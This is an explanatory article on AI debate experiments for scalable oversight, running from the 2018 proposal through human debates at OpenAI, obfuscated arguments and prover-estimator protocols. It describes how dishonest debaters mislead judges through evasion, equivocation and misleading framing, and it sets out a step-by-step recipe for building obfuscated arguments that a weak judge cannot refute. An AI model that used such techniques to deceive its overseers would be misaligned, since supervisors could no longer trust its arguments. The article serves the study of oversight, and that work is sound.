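# Multi-turn writing and judging protocols in AI debate experiments

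## What an AI debate experiment consists of

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for their supervisors to answer alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, a person judges which of them argued better, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that someone who could not work out the answer can still follow an argument about it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since tested it in experiments, some with people in every role and some with language models as debaters, judges or both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes it from another technique called debate, in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote, without a judge.

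An experiment starts from a question whose answer the researchers already know, usually with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong. Each *debater*, a person or a model, argues for one answer and earns a reward when the judge favours that answer. The researchers normally assign the sides, and the debater assigned the correct answer is called honest and the other dishonest, regardless of what either believes. A *turn* is one contribution by one speaker, a *round* is one turn by each debater, and the *transcript* is the text of all the turns in order. The *judge*, who knows less than the debaters, reads the transcript and gives a *verdict*, which can be a choice of one answer or a probability for each.

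The researchers then calculate judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known answers. This number is hard to interpret on its own because some questions are easy to guess, so they also put the same kind of question to judges in a comparison condition. These judges might read no arguments, or they might hear from a single expert who is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time, a setup called consultancy.

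### Why the judge knows less than everyone else

Debate is meant to settle questions that nobody can check, but researchers test it on questions with known answers. Irving and Askell (2019) explain why in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. If a source of truth exists, developers can train a model on it directly and don't need debate, but without one, nobody can tell whether the debate reached the right answer. They suggest beginning with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. The judge has to know less than the debaters, because otherwise the researchers could simply ask the judge.

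Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, generalized this proposal into what is now called sandwiching. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of non-experts and that of experts (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or a textbook. Clinicians mark the results only at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone might be in with a more capable system, except that in the experiment someone can catch their mistakes. Bowman and colleagues used the answer key of a multiple-choice test instead of experts, as do most debate experiments.

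Experimenters usually have to create the gap between debater and judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, as a substitute for greater reasoning skill. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judges could not see. They caution that the result may not carry over to gaps in reasoning skill.

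Only some questions are suitable for debate. Irving and Askell want the wrong answer to be plausible, since otherwise the honest debater wins for uninteresting reasons. They also want a full proof of the right answer to be longer than the debate allows, or one debater could write it out. And the judge must be able to check something. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not, they can't say anything useful about it.

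Many later experiments draw their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test built for language models. It has 6,737 four-option questions on 381 texts, mostly science-fiction stories, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some annotators read the whole text before answering, while others had 45 seconds per question. The 3,360 questions that most of the hurried annotators got wrong form a subset called QuALITY-HARD. The majority vote of a new group of unhurried readers matched the marked answer on 93.5% of a sample of all questions and on 89.1% of the hard ones in it. A debate judge who scores 85% on hard questions is therefore about 4 percentage points below the practical ceiling.

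### The 2018 proposal

The game that Irving and colleagues described has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

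Only one debater can win, so the game is zero-sum and neither debater can gain by helping the other. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later used *p* for the first debater's probability of winning, which makes its expected payoff *p* and the other debater's 1 − *p*.

The judge needs an instruction, such as the paper's example, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Under this instruction the judge decides which debater won, whereas in most later experiments the judge decides which answer is right. Michael and colleagues, for instance, told their judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They also dropped the expectation that judges should vote against any debater caught in a lie, because their honest debaters sometimes misread the story.

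"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the format with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no answer. The debate never covers the beaches, the prices or the weather in February, because the debaters follow only one line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones. The judge has to trust that strong debaters would have picked a different line if it could have changed the result. A debate can therefore consist of a few short statements, and a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case. Irving and colleagues thought human judges might find this last rule unnatural.

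In the proposal, the debaters choose their own answers, so nobody has to lie. The experiments assign sides because people may be inclined to tell the truth even when a lie would win, and a debate between two truthful people doesn't show how well lying works.

### The assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie

Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A dishonest debater has to keep a false story consistent with whatever the judge can check, while the honest debater has to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

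Irving and Askell treated the claim as one that has to be tested in each setting. It could easily fail if the judge already believes the falsehood and rates arguments by how agreeable their conclusions are, which psychologists call belief bias. They suspected that debate improves the answers of judges above some threshold and amplifies the errors of judges below it, but they did not know which side most people are on.

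The theoretical support comes from an analogy with computers. Replace the human judge with a program *H* that never errs but has limited computing power: its running time can grow only as a polynomial in the length of the question, roughly a fixed power of it. Give the debaters unlimited computing power. Without debaters, the program can answer only the questions *q* that it can compute directly. With one debater, who supplies a proof *x*, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With two, Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and Alice wins if she has some statement that survives every possible reply:

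∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements may also grow as a polynomial, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

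Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice gives a total for the primes below a billion and a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and after about thirty splits they are arguing over a single number, which the judge tests. The judge can therefore expose a false total with some addition and one primality test.

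The proof assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters who can compute anything, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. The second assumption matters a great deal. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) recounts Barnes's 2020 finding that a debater with limited computing power can easily produce a false argument that an equally able opponent cannot easily refute, which is the opposite of the central claim. Theorists have since designed rules under which honesty wins for certain kinds of problem.

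In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice argues that a claim is true because most published papers support it, and says that two thirds of them do. If no majority really supports it, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then pick one at random from her two thirds and have at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one misreported paper is enough to erase the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues' rules let Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile. For problems that break down into sturdier pieces, they prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The proof treats human judgment as a black box that returns correct answers, so experiments have to test how good real judges are.

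### Digits, cats and dogs

Dialogue systems in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images. The debaters saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset, and the judge did not. The debaters took turns revealing one nonzero pixel (part of the pen stroke) until the judge had seen four or six. They could not falsify pixels, but they could choose pixels to mislead the judge.

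The researchers trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from four or six random nonzero pixels, and left it unchanged during the games. The debaters needed no training. They chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations (here 10,000 per move) and favours those that end well. The search had full access to the judge.

In one version, both debaters declared a digit in advance, and the debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. In the other, the dishonest debater declared nothing and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The last two columns show the share of games the honest debater won.

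| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | First to move | No digit declared | Digit declared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | dishonest | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | mean of both | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | dishonest | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | mean of both | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the headline result, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures come from different tasks. On random pixels the judge chose among ten digits, while in debates with declared digits it compared only two scores. The researchers let the dishonest debater try all nine wrong digits on each image and counted its best attempt, which partly offset the judge's easier task. Debates without a declaration are the fairer comparison because they keep all ten digits open. With six pixels, they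 raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4%, which is still a clear gain given that the judge was unchanged.

The table also shows how much the rules matter. Making the dishonest debater commit to a digit helped the honest debater by about 25 points with four pixels, because a debater who has not committed can fit the lie to the pixels already revealed. Whoever moved second had an advantage throughout. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous turns as one remedy, so that neither debater sees the other's new statement before making their own. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, probably because the ban on blank pixels kept an honest debater from showing the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

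In the second game, which was designed for people, two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The judge can't see the photograph, only the rectangles the debaters draw on a blank background. Both can say anything, but each may reveal only one true pixel per debate. If Alice falsely says that a spot is green, Bob can use his pixel to prove her wrong, so if he doesn't, he more or less concedes the point. The honest player tries to narrow the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions until a single pixel can settle it.

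Staff at OpenAI played this game informally and the honest player usually won, but they didn't publish how many games they played. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, adds that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. Irving and Askell explain that a judge can ask each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in fifteen seconds, and a human liar will stumble. The honest player then wins because people are slow at inventing details, a weakness that an AI debater might not share.

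### Three quantities an experiment might estimate

A figure such as "the judge was right 80% of the time" can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse.

The simplest measure is the judge's accuracy with the particular debaters in the experiment, which every experiment with an answer key reports. It differs from a debater's win rate, which measures persuasiveness, because a debater can win more often on both sides of a question without making the judge more accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measures the two separately. For win rates, each pair of debaters argues both sides of every question. For judge accuracy, two copies of the same model debate each other.

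The proposal depends on the judge's accuracy when both debaters play as well as possible, because training would push them toward that level of play. The accuracy observed in an experiment can be higher or lower than this. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters overlooked strong strategies or gave up too easily. Their honest debaters also overlooked useful evidence, which would have lowered accuracy. The digit game comes closest to measuring accuracy under best play, since a search with full access to the judge chose every move. People arguing about a story have no comparable way to choose their arguments.

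Irving and Askell's central question is whether, for a given task and judge, the *winning strategy* is honest. They point out that honesty could win in an experiment with randomly picked debaters even if more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. High accuracy under best play does not quite settle the question either. Suppose the honest debater wins 60% of games between perfect players. A debater who had to choose one policy for every question should choose honesty, but the judge would be wrong in 40% of games, and a debater who could recognise those questions in advance would do better to lie on them. With declared digits and six pixels, the dishonest debater won about 11% of games, so training by debate would have rewarded the wrong answer on those images.

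## Free-text debates among hired experts and the rules added to repair them, from 2019

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran free-text debates at OpenAI. People filled every role, and some of the debaters were contractors. The goal was to learn how a non-expert can get correct answers from an expert. If a company pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, the physicist has little reason to get them right, and the same problem would arise with an AI system trained on lay approval. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* (2020) how they rewrote the rules of debate over those six months, usually because the dishonest debater had found a way to win. They published examples of the failures but no win rates, so it is unclear how often the debates went wrong.

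### From crowdworkers to a 90% target

The first debates had almost no structure. Two debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show many of these transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They would compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and with a harder baseline, their accuracy after reading a single explanation that argued for either the right or the wrong answer.

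The team dropped the plan because crowdworkers hurried through the tasks, even when screened for cleverness, and because it suspected that judges needed to be able to question the debaters. It then brought in better judges and let them interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even with very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, so careless judging could not be the whole explanation.

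They also came to think that a statistical comparison was the wrong test. The case for debate rests on honesty having a systematic advantage, because the honest debater can always steer the argument to the flaw in the dishonest one. A debate format could beat a baseline by several points without giving honesty that advantage. The team therefore set a much higher target. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide, and experimenters and participants should feel that a dishonest answer was at a fundamental disadvantage. Seeing that a format is nowhere near 90% takes far fewer debates than detecting a small difference between two groups, so the team could try new rules quickly.

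From then on, the researchers mostly tested on themselves. When the dishonest debater won, they tried to isolate the trick and write a rule against it. If a format held up, they planned to attack it with harder questions, outside testers and cash bounties. This is a good way to find faults but a weak way to show that a format works, because the players knew what each rule was for and nobody measured how well the judges would have done without a debate.

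### Thinking Physics

The team tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full while the judge saw only short quotes, a design that many later experiments use. They settled instead on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require careful conceptual understanding but very little mathematics. One problem asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Debaters can quote a story to give the judge missing facts, but in the physics debates the judge lacked the concepts, a problem the team thought debate would eventually have to handle.

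They wanted six things from a question:

1. Intelligent, attentive judges often get it wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right.
2. The experimenters understand it well enough to follow which claims in the debate are true.
3. No single argument settles it.
4. It needs little formal mathematics, where the team was already fairly confident that debate would work.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not only because they have seen what happens.
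6. Anyone who understands the problem can see that there is one right answer.

The first two conflict, though experimenters can partly compensate by reading the solution and discussing it. A question about the odd behaviour of slinkies failed the fifth. Videos show what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. Several other questions failed the sixth, and the team noticed only when they started writing the dishonest side and found that it had a reasonable case.

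Barnes and colleagues were looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", and chose questions to expose faults. They did not publish a failure rate, and such a rate would not measure how well debate works on ordinary questions.

### Evasion, framing and the order of speaking

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could avoid committing to a definite position. In one exchange about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Often both sides repeated the most persuasive part of their case in slightly different words, without narrowing the disagreement.

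The dishonest debater could also win by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true but, within that framework, led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking their opponent's framework than when they built and defended a case of their own. Another researcher, Evan Hubinger, worried about a similar imbalance between attack and defence, which is familiar from competitive policy debate. The team also worried that speaking first or last might give a debater an advantage. Later experimenters measured this effect with language models.

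To prevent evasion, the team made the debates recursive. Each debater breaks their case into a few short sub-claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round is entirely about one of those objections, so neither debater can change the subject. Whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the whole debate. To deal with framing and order, the team made the rounds symmetrical. Both debaters write at the same time, both must present their own case, and both can attack the other's.

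A round under these rules ran as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both simultaneously write an argument of two to four sub-claims. The claim or objection and its supporting sub-claims may take up 250 characters in total.
3. Both simultaneously write objections to the other's argument. These can target one sub-claim or the way the sub-claims fit together. Each debater has 250 characters for all of their objections.
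4. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
5. If anyone has challenged an objection, one challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round.
6. If nobody has, or if the debate has reached its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides.

The team had not settled who should pick the objection in step 5, and for the time being let the dishonest debater pick. This made the test harsher, because the honest debater had to be able to win on any objection still in dispute. The judge could read the earlier rounds for context but was supposed to rule on the last one, by deciding whether the claim together with the objection was more accurate and helpful than the claim alone.

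### The iceberg

Recursion also made ambiguity worse. With 250 characters, a debater can rarely say exactly what a phrase means, and the phrase is even harder to interpret once a round has taken a sub-claim out of context. A dishonest debater can wait to see how the opponent attacks and then choose the most convenient meaning.

The team ran into this with a question about an iceberg that has a large air bubble inside it and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The water does not spill, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and losing some air hardly changes the iceberg's weight. The ice does sink, so more of it is under water, but the bubble no longer takes up room there.

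"The iceberg's displacement" can therefore mean two things, and the argument needs both of them.

| What "the iceberg" covers | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the ice | true | does not follow |
| The ice and the air inside it | false | would follow |

If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the ice. If the honest debater accepts the increase but denies that water spills, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the whole object. Each answer sounds fine by itself. The honest debater can try to explain that the word has changed meaning between rounds, but this takes space and is hard for a judge to follow, and in the team's experience it did not work reliably. The judge can't just punish vagueness, because honest debaters can't avoid it either, and most of what an expert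 might need to explain is harder than displacement.

The team responded with *cross-examination*, which works as if a copy of each debater were saved whenever they wrote something. The opponent can later question that copy, which answers without knowing anything that has happened since. Questions and answers are each limited to 200 characters. The questioner can ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless someone quotes it.

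In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the safer meaning. If it usually answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it usually answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases, since the air leaves instead of sinking. If its answers vary between attempts, the honest debater shows the judge both. The copy can also refuse to choose. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could then rephrase the question and eventually show the judge a record of evasion, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

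Human debaters can't be copied, so their debates used substitutes such as backtracking. If an answer surprises the questioner, the debaters return to the round where the phrase in question first appeared, the other debater commits to a meaning, and they continue from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back indefinitely.

The other substitute used teams of two. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob has adapted his answer to suit the later debate. Bob's partner, who has been out of the room, reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate. The team had not yet tried this, and a commenter on the post pointed out that a random guess is right half the time, so anyone who expects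 to lose should make the accusation whether or not they believe it.

Cross-examination also lets debate settle harder problems in theory. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had shown that debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, but it can't go further, because the whole game has to fit into a transcript the judge can read. Some very long computations have intermediate states too big to describe to the judge. The dishonest debater can describe each state vaguely, and the honest debater then can't tell which half of the computation contains the error, because a vague state might fit either. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate for any single digit of any state. If the copy's answers are consistent, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to the entire computation before the argument begins. According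 to the team's proof, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long.

This result applies to perfect players. The team noted that the rule might behave strangely in training, since a dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies, which all reason alike. They suspected the resulting game has no equilibrium.

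### What the judge was told to assume

The judge's instructions were to assume that at least one of the two debaters never lies or misleads. A debater caught lying therefore loses, however good the rest of their case is, and the judge can accept as true anything both debaters agree on.

A judge who weighs the overall strength of each case has to understand both cases, and a layperson judging two accounts of buoyancy probably doesn't. With the honesty assumption, one contradiction is enough, and a person can often recognise a contradiction between two short answers without knowing any physics. (The judges in Michael and colleagues' later experiment did not follow this norm, for reasons given above.)

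The assumption can be false, since two AI debaters might both lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy if a fully honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, regardless of how the judge handles two liars. They were less comfortable about training, because a new debater starts out far from perfect honesty. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater may gain nothing by lying slightly less than before.

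The team was also unhappy with the instructions for debates that end early. When nobody challenged any objection, the judge was supposed to assume that the conceded objections were probably good and that there were no other obvious ones. But debaters concede and object for tactical reasons. A debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has better odds than that, even a bad one. The honest debater should fight an objection only if this gives a better chance of winning than conceding it. The judge can therefore infer much less from a concession than the instructions implied, and the team had no better rule.

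### Further repairs in 2020

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes further repairs. Debaters now argued about which answer to a question was better instead of whether a claim was true, because a claim can be hard to call true or false. Each round also included the question of which answer was better given everything both sides had said in that round. An honest debater who faced true but misleading claims could choose that question for the next round and explain why the claims were misleading.

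The team had also considered choosing at random whose objection to pursue, but a dishonest debater could then raise the same question on every turn, and the debate would never reach anything the judge could decide. Under the new rule, a debater could choose the next topic by giving up a small part of their score. If neither was willing to do so, the debate ended.

Barnes and Christiano switched to a proper scoring rule for probabilities, under which a debater expects the highest score by stating the probability they actually hold. Awarding the win to whoever was closer to the outcome would teach both debaters to exaggerate. If the honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. With a logarithmic score, for example, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one when the claim is true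 but loses about 5.3 when it is false, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

They also returned to using online workers as judges, but screened them more strictly. Applicants had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. To stop debaters arguing over the wording of a problem, the team added a *question-definer*, who knew about as much physics as the judge. This person said what the problem meant without seeing the debate or the solution.

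### Obfuscated arguments

None of these rules dealt with a problem the team had already noticed in 2019. Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that, without friction, they squirt equally far, because otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

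Recursion does not help here. In the prime-counting game of the 2018 proposal, the honest debater always knew which half of the range had the false count. But if both debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate over long ones, the dishonest debater can announce a total that is 16 too high and spread the excess evenly over the two halves. Both halves then look equally plausible, so the honest debater has to pick one at random and leave about half of the excess behind. After four such splits, an excess of only about one remains, and the next few splits will probably miss it before the range is short enough to count.

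By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano regarded what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem* as the main obstacle. An obfuscated argument fails because of very few bad steps and is too big to search for them. Both debaters know that it is wrong somewhere, but the honest debater can say at most that any one step has a small chance of being false.

Their recipe for writing one is surprisingly mechanical, and it is easiest to see in logic. Read *X* ⇒ *Y* as "if *X*, then *Y*", which is false only when *X* is true and *Y* is false. Say the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim *F*. They pick a statement *A* that has about a 50% chance of being true, and they argue:

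1. *A*
2. *A* ⇒ *F*

One of these must be false, and nobody can tell which without knowing about *A*. To defend *A*, they pick another even-odds statement *B* and argue for *B* ⇒ *A* and for (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. They defend the second line in the same way with a statement *C*. Exactly one of the resulting four steps is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, of which 1,023 are true. A judge who looks at one step will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

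Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography using RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by running a standard test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. An honest debater who always knew which half to attack would be able to factor the number, and a lot of cryptography relies on this being infeasible. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone for long, since a judge can see that finding factors is harder than checking a proof. The physics arguments worried them more, because these looked like something an honest expert would write.

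As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. These arguments couldn't be recognised by their length or by the fact that a single error would sink them, because honest arguments turned out to have both features too. Two honest arguments written out for comparison had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument filled in. At the final steps, the widest gap between the debaters' probabilities was 100% against 96%, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Experts usually reach their answers by shortcuts they trust from experience, which they can't use in a debate with a layperson.

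The evidence for this is a set of worked examples by people who were trying to produce them. A commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. But if the finding is right, it limits debate severely. A judge can trust an argument only if random checking would have exposed a flaw, either because the argument is short enough to check or because it would take many errors to overturn it. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

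### If the debaters could find every flaw

The character limits existed to save the judge's time, which in theory is easier to save. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the number of bits (binary digits) of the question and transcript that a judge must look at to reach the right verdict.

Their method goes like this. Picture a computation as a circuit of *s* simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs, or accepts her work. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then reads the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks them. The judge has read log₂ *s* + 3 bits and ignored everything else. (The paper calls this cross-examination as well, although nobody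 asks a question.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length *n*. They also prove that the judge needs at least about log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on the whole input. For a million-bit input they give a figure of around 20 bits, which is close to this minimum, though their general formula can give more. A circuit with a trillion gates would require only 43 bits.

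All of this assumes that Bob can find the bad gate. The debaters in these proofs have unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments can't arise. Alice also has to write out the entire computation. The paper leaves open whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters have ordinary limits, and whether real debates between language models behave this way at all.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

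One way to avoid obfuscation is to give up recursion. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the debaters write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, and the honest debater can always win with little more effort than writing that argument takes. The judge may need to rule on only a single step. But a debater who wrote a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version of an argument a person can follow may be far too long to produce, even when the version an AI can follow is short, which was the original reason for using recursion.

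*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but changes the second debater's task. Alice, the *prover*, states an answer and breaks it into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than looking for the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues from there. In each round she also predicts whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is higher or lower than his next set of estimates will imply, and she earns points if she is right. In the last round the judge decides whether one small claim is true, and the final score depends on how far Bob's probability was from that ruling.

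Suppose Alice presents ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, and if she repeats this in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Alice can't exploit a flaw she can't find. When nobody could find the mistake, the honest opponent lost under the older protocols, but under this one the debater who made the argument loses.

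This puts an honest Alice at a disadvantage, because Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument by slightly lowering every probability. The proof that she can still win relies on a condition called *stability*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A small ρ means that no single piece of evidence matters very much. For a majority vote in which two thirds of the papers support the claim, ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all *q* sub-claims to be true, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is *q*.

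For a debate with *d* levels of sub-claims, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A prover who gives the right answer on only a fraction *f* of questions can expect at most *f*/ρ^(d+1), plus an error term that Bob can shrink by computing more. The honest prover's expected payoff is therefore higher, but not by much. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest payoff is about 0.0002, and training would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal.

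Brown-Cohen and colleagues need several further assumptions. Alice, the prover, must be able to answer every sub-claim she raises, and the judge's ruling on a small claim counts as correct by definition. The number of sub-claims per round, q, has to be small because Bob's computation grows as 2^(3q). The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and training must let Bob adapt to whatever strategy Alice has settled on. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this to accepting a false claim, and they suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematics and debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

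The main theorem in the first version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who then joined as authors, found the mistake and fixed it in the July 2026 revision.

Those three and Brown-Cohen also wrote the 2026 paper in which Bob can win by showing that an argument is too fragile. If he can't show this, he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate moves to that one. The paper's contribution is a method for setting the probabilities of this draw. For any rule that combines sub-claims into a conclusion, Bob can solve a linear program (a standard kind of optimisation problem) to get a probability for each sub-claim. If he draws with these probabilities, he lands on a false sub-claim at least once in ρ tries. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, which is much more realistic than requiring him to know which ones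 are false.

At the last level the judge rules on a single sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it matches the ruling. Over *d* levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each of five levels, checking everything would require about 9.5 billion rulings. With ρ = 4, one debate would catch a false answer with probability at least 1/1,024, so about 3,000 debates, each ending in one ruling, would catch it with 95% probability. That is far fewer rulings, but still a lot of human judgments for one question.

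Li and colleagues improve on the prover-estimator protocol. Their guarantee holds for each individual question, and neither debater has to adapt to the other's strategy. But their protocol works for exactly the same class of arguments, and they prove that no protocol can do substantially better under the usual assumptions. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every level, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d rulings to find the flaw. This limit holds only if the judge's reasoning stays hidden, as their black-box model of human judgment assumes. A faster protocol would have to relax that assumption, for example by exploiting known structure in how people judge, but they doubt that the methods that do this for computer programs would work for people.

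## One argument for each answer and a 90-second reading limit, 2022

The OpenAI team had planned to compare crowdworkers' accuracy with and without arguments, but dropped the plan partly because the workers hurried. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University ran a comparison of this kind in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired people to write one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text, then deliberately gave other people only 90 seconds to decide which answer was right. The arguments did not improve the second group's accuracy.

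The group eventually wanted to train language models to argue for competing answers and cite evidence, but first needed to know whether such arguments help a reader. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) explains that the language models of the time struggled with long texts, so the group expected to learn more about the whole approach from skilled human writers.

### Writing the arguments

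The texts and questions came from a draft of QuALITY. Of each question's three wrong options, the experiment needed one that someone could plausibly defend, so Parrish and colleagues looked for options that met at least one of two criteria:

- At least three of the five annotators who had 45 seconds per question had chosen it.
- More than half of the annotators who had read the whole text had named it the best distractor, meaning the strongest of the options they had rejected.

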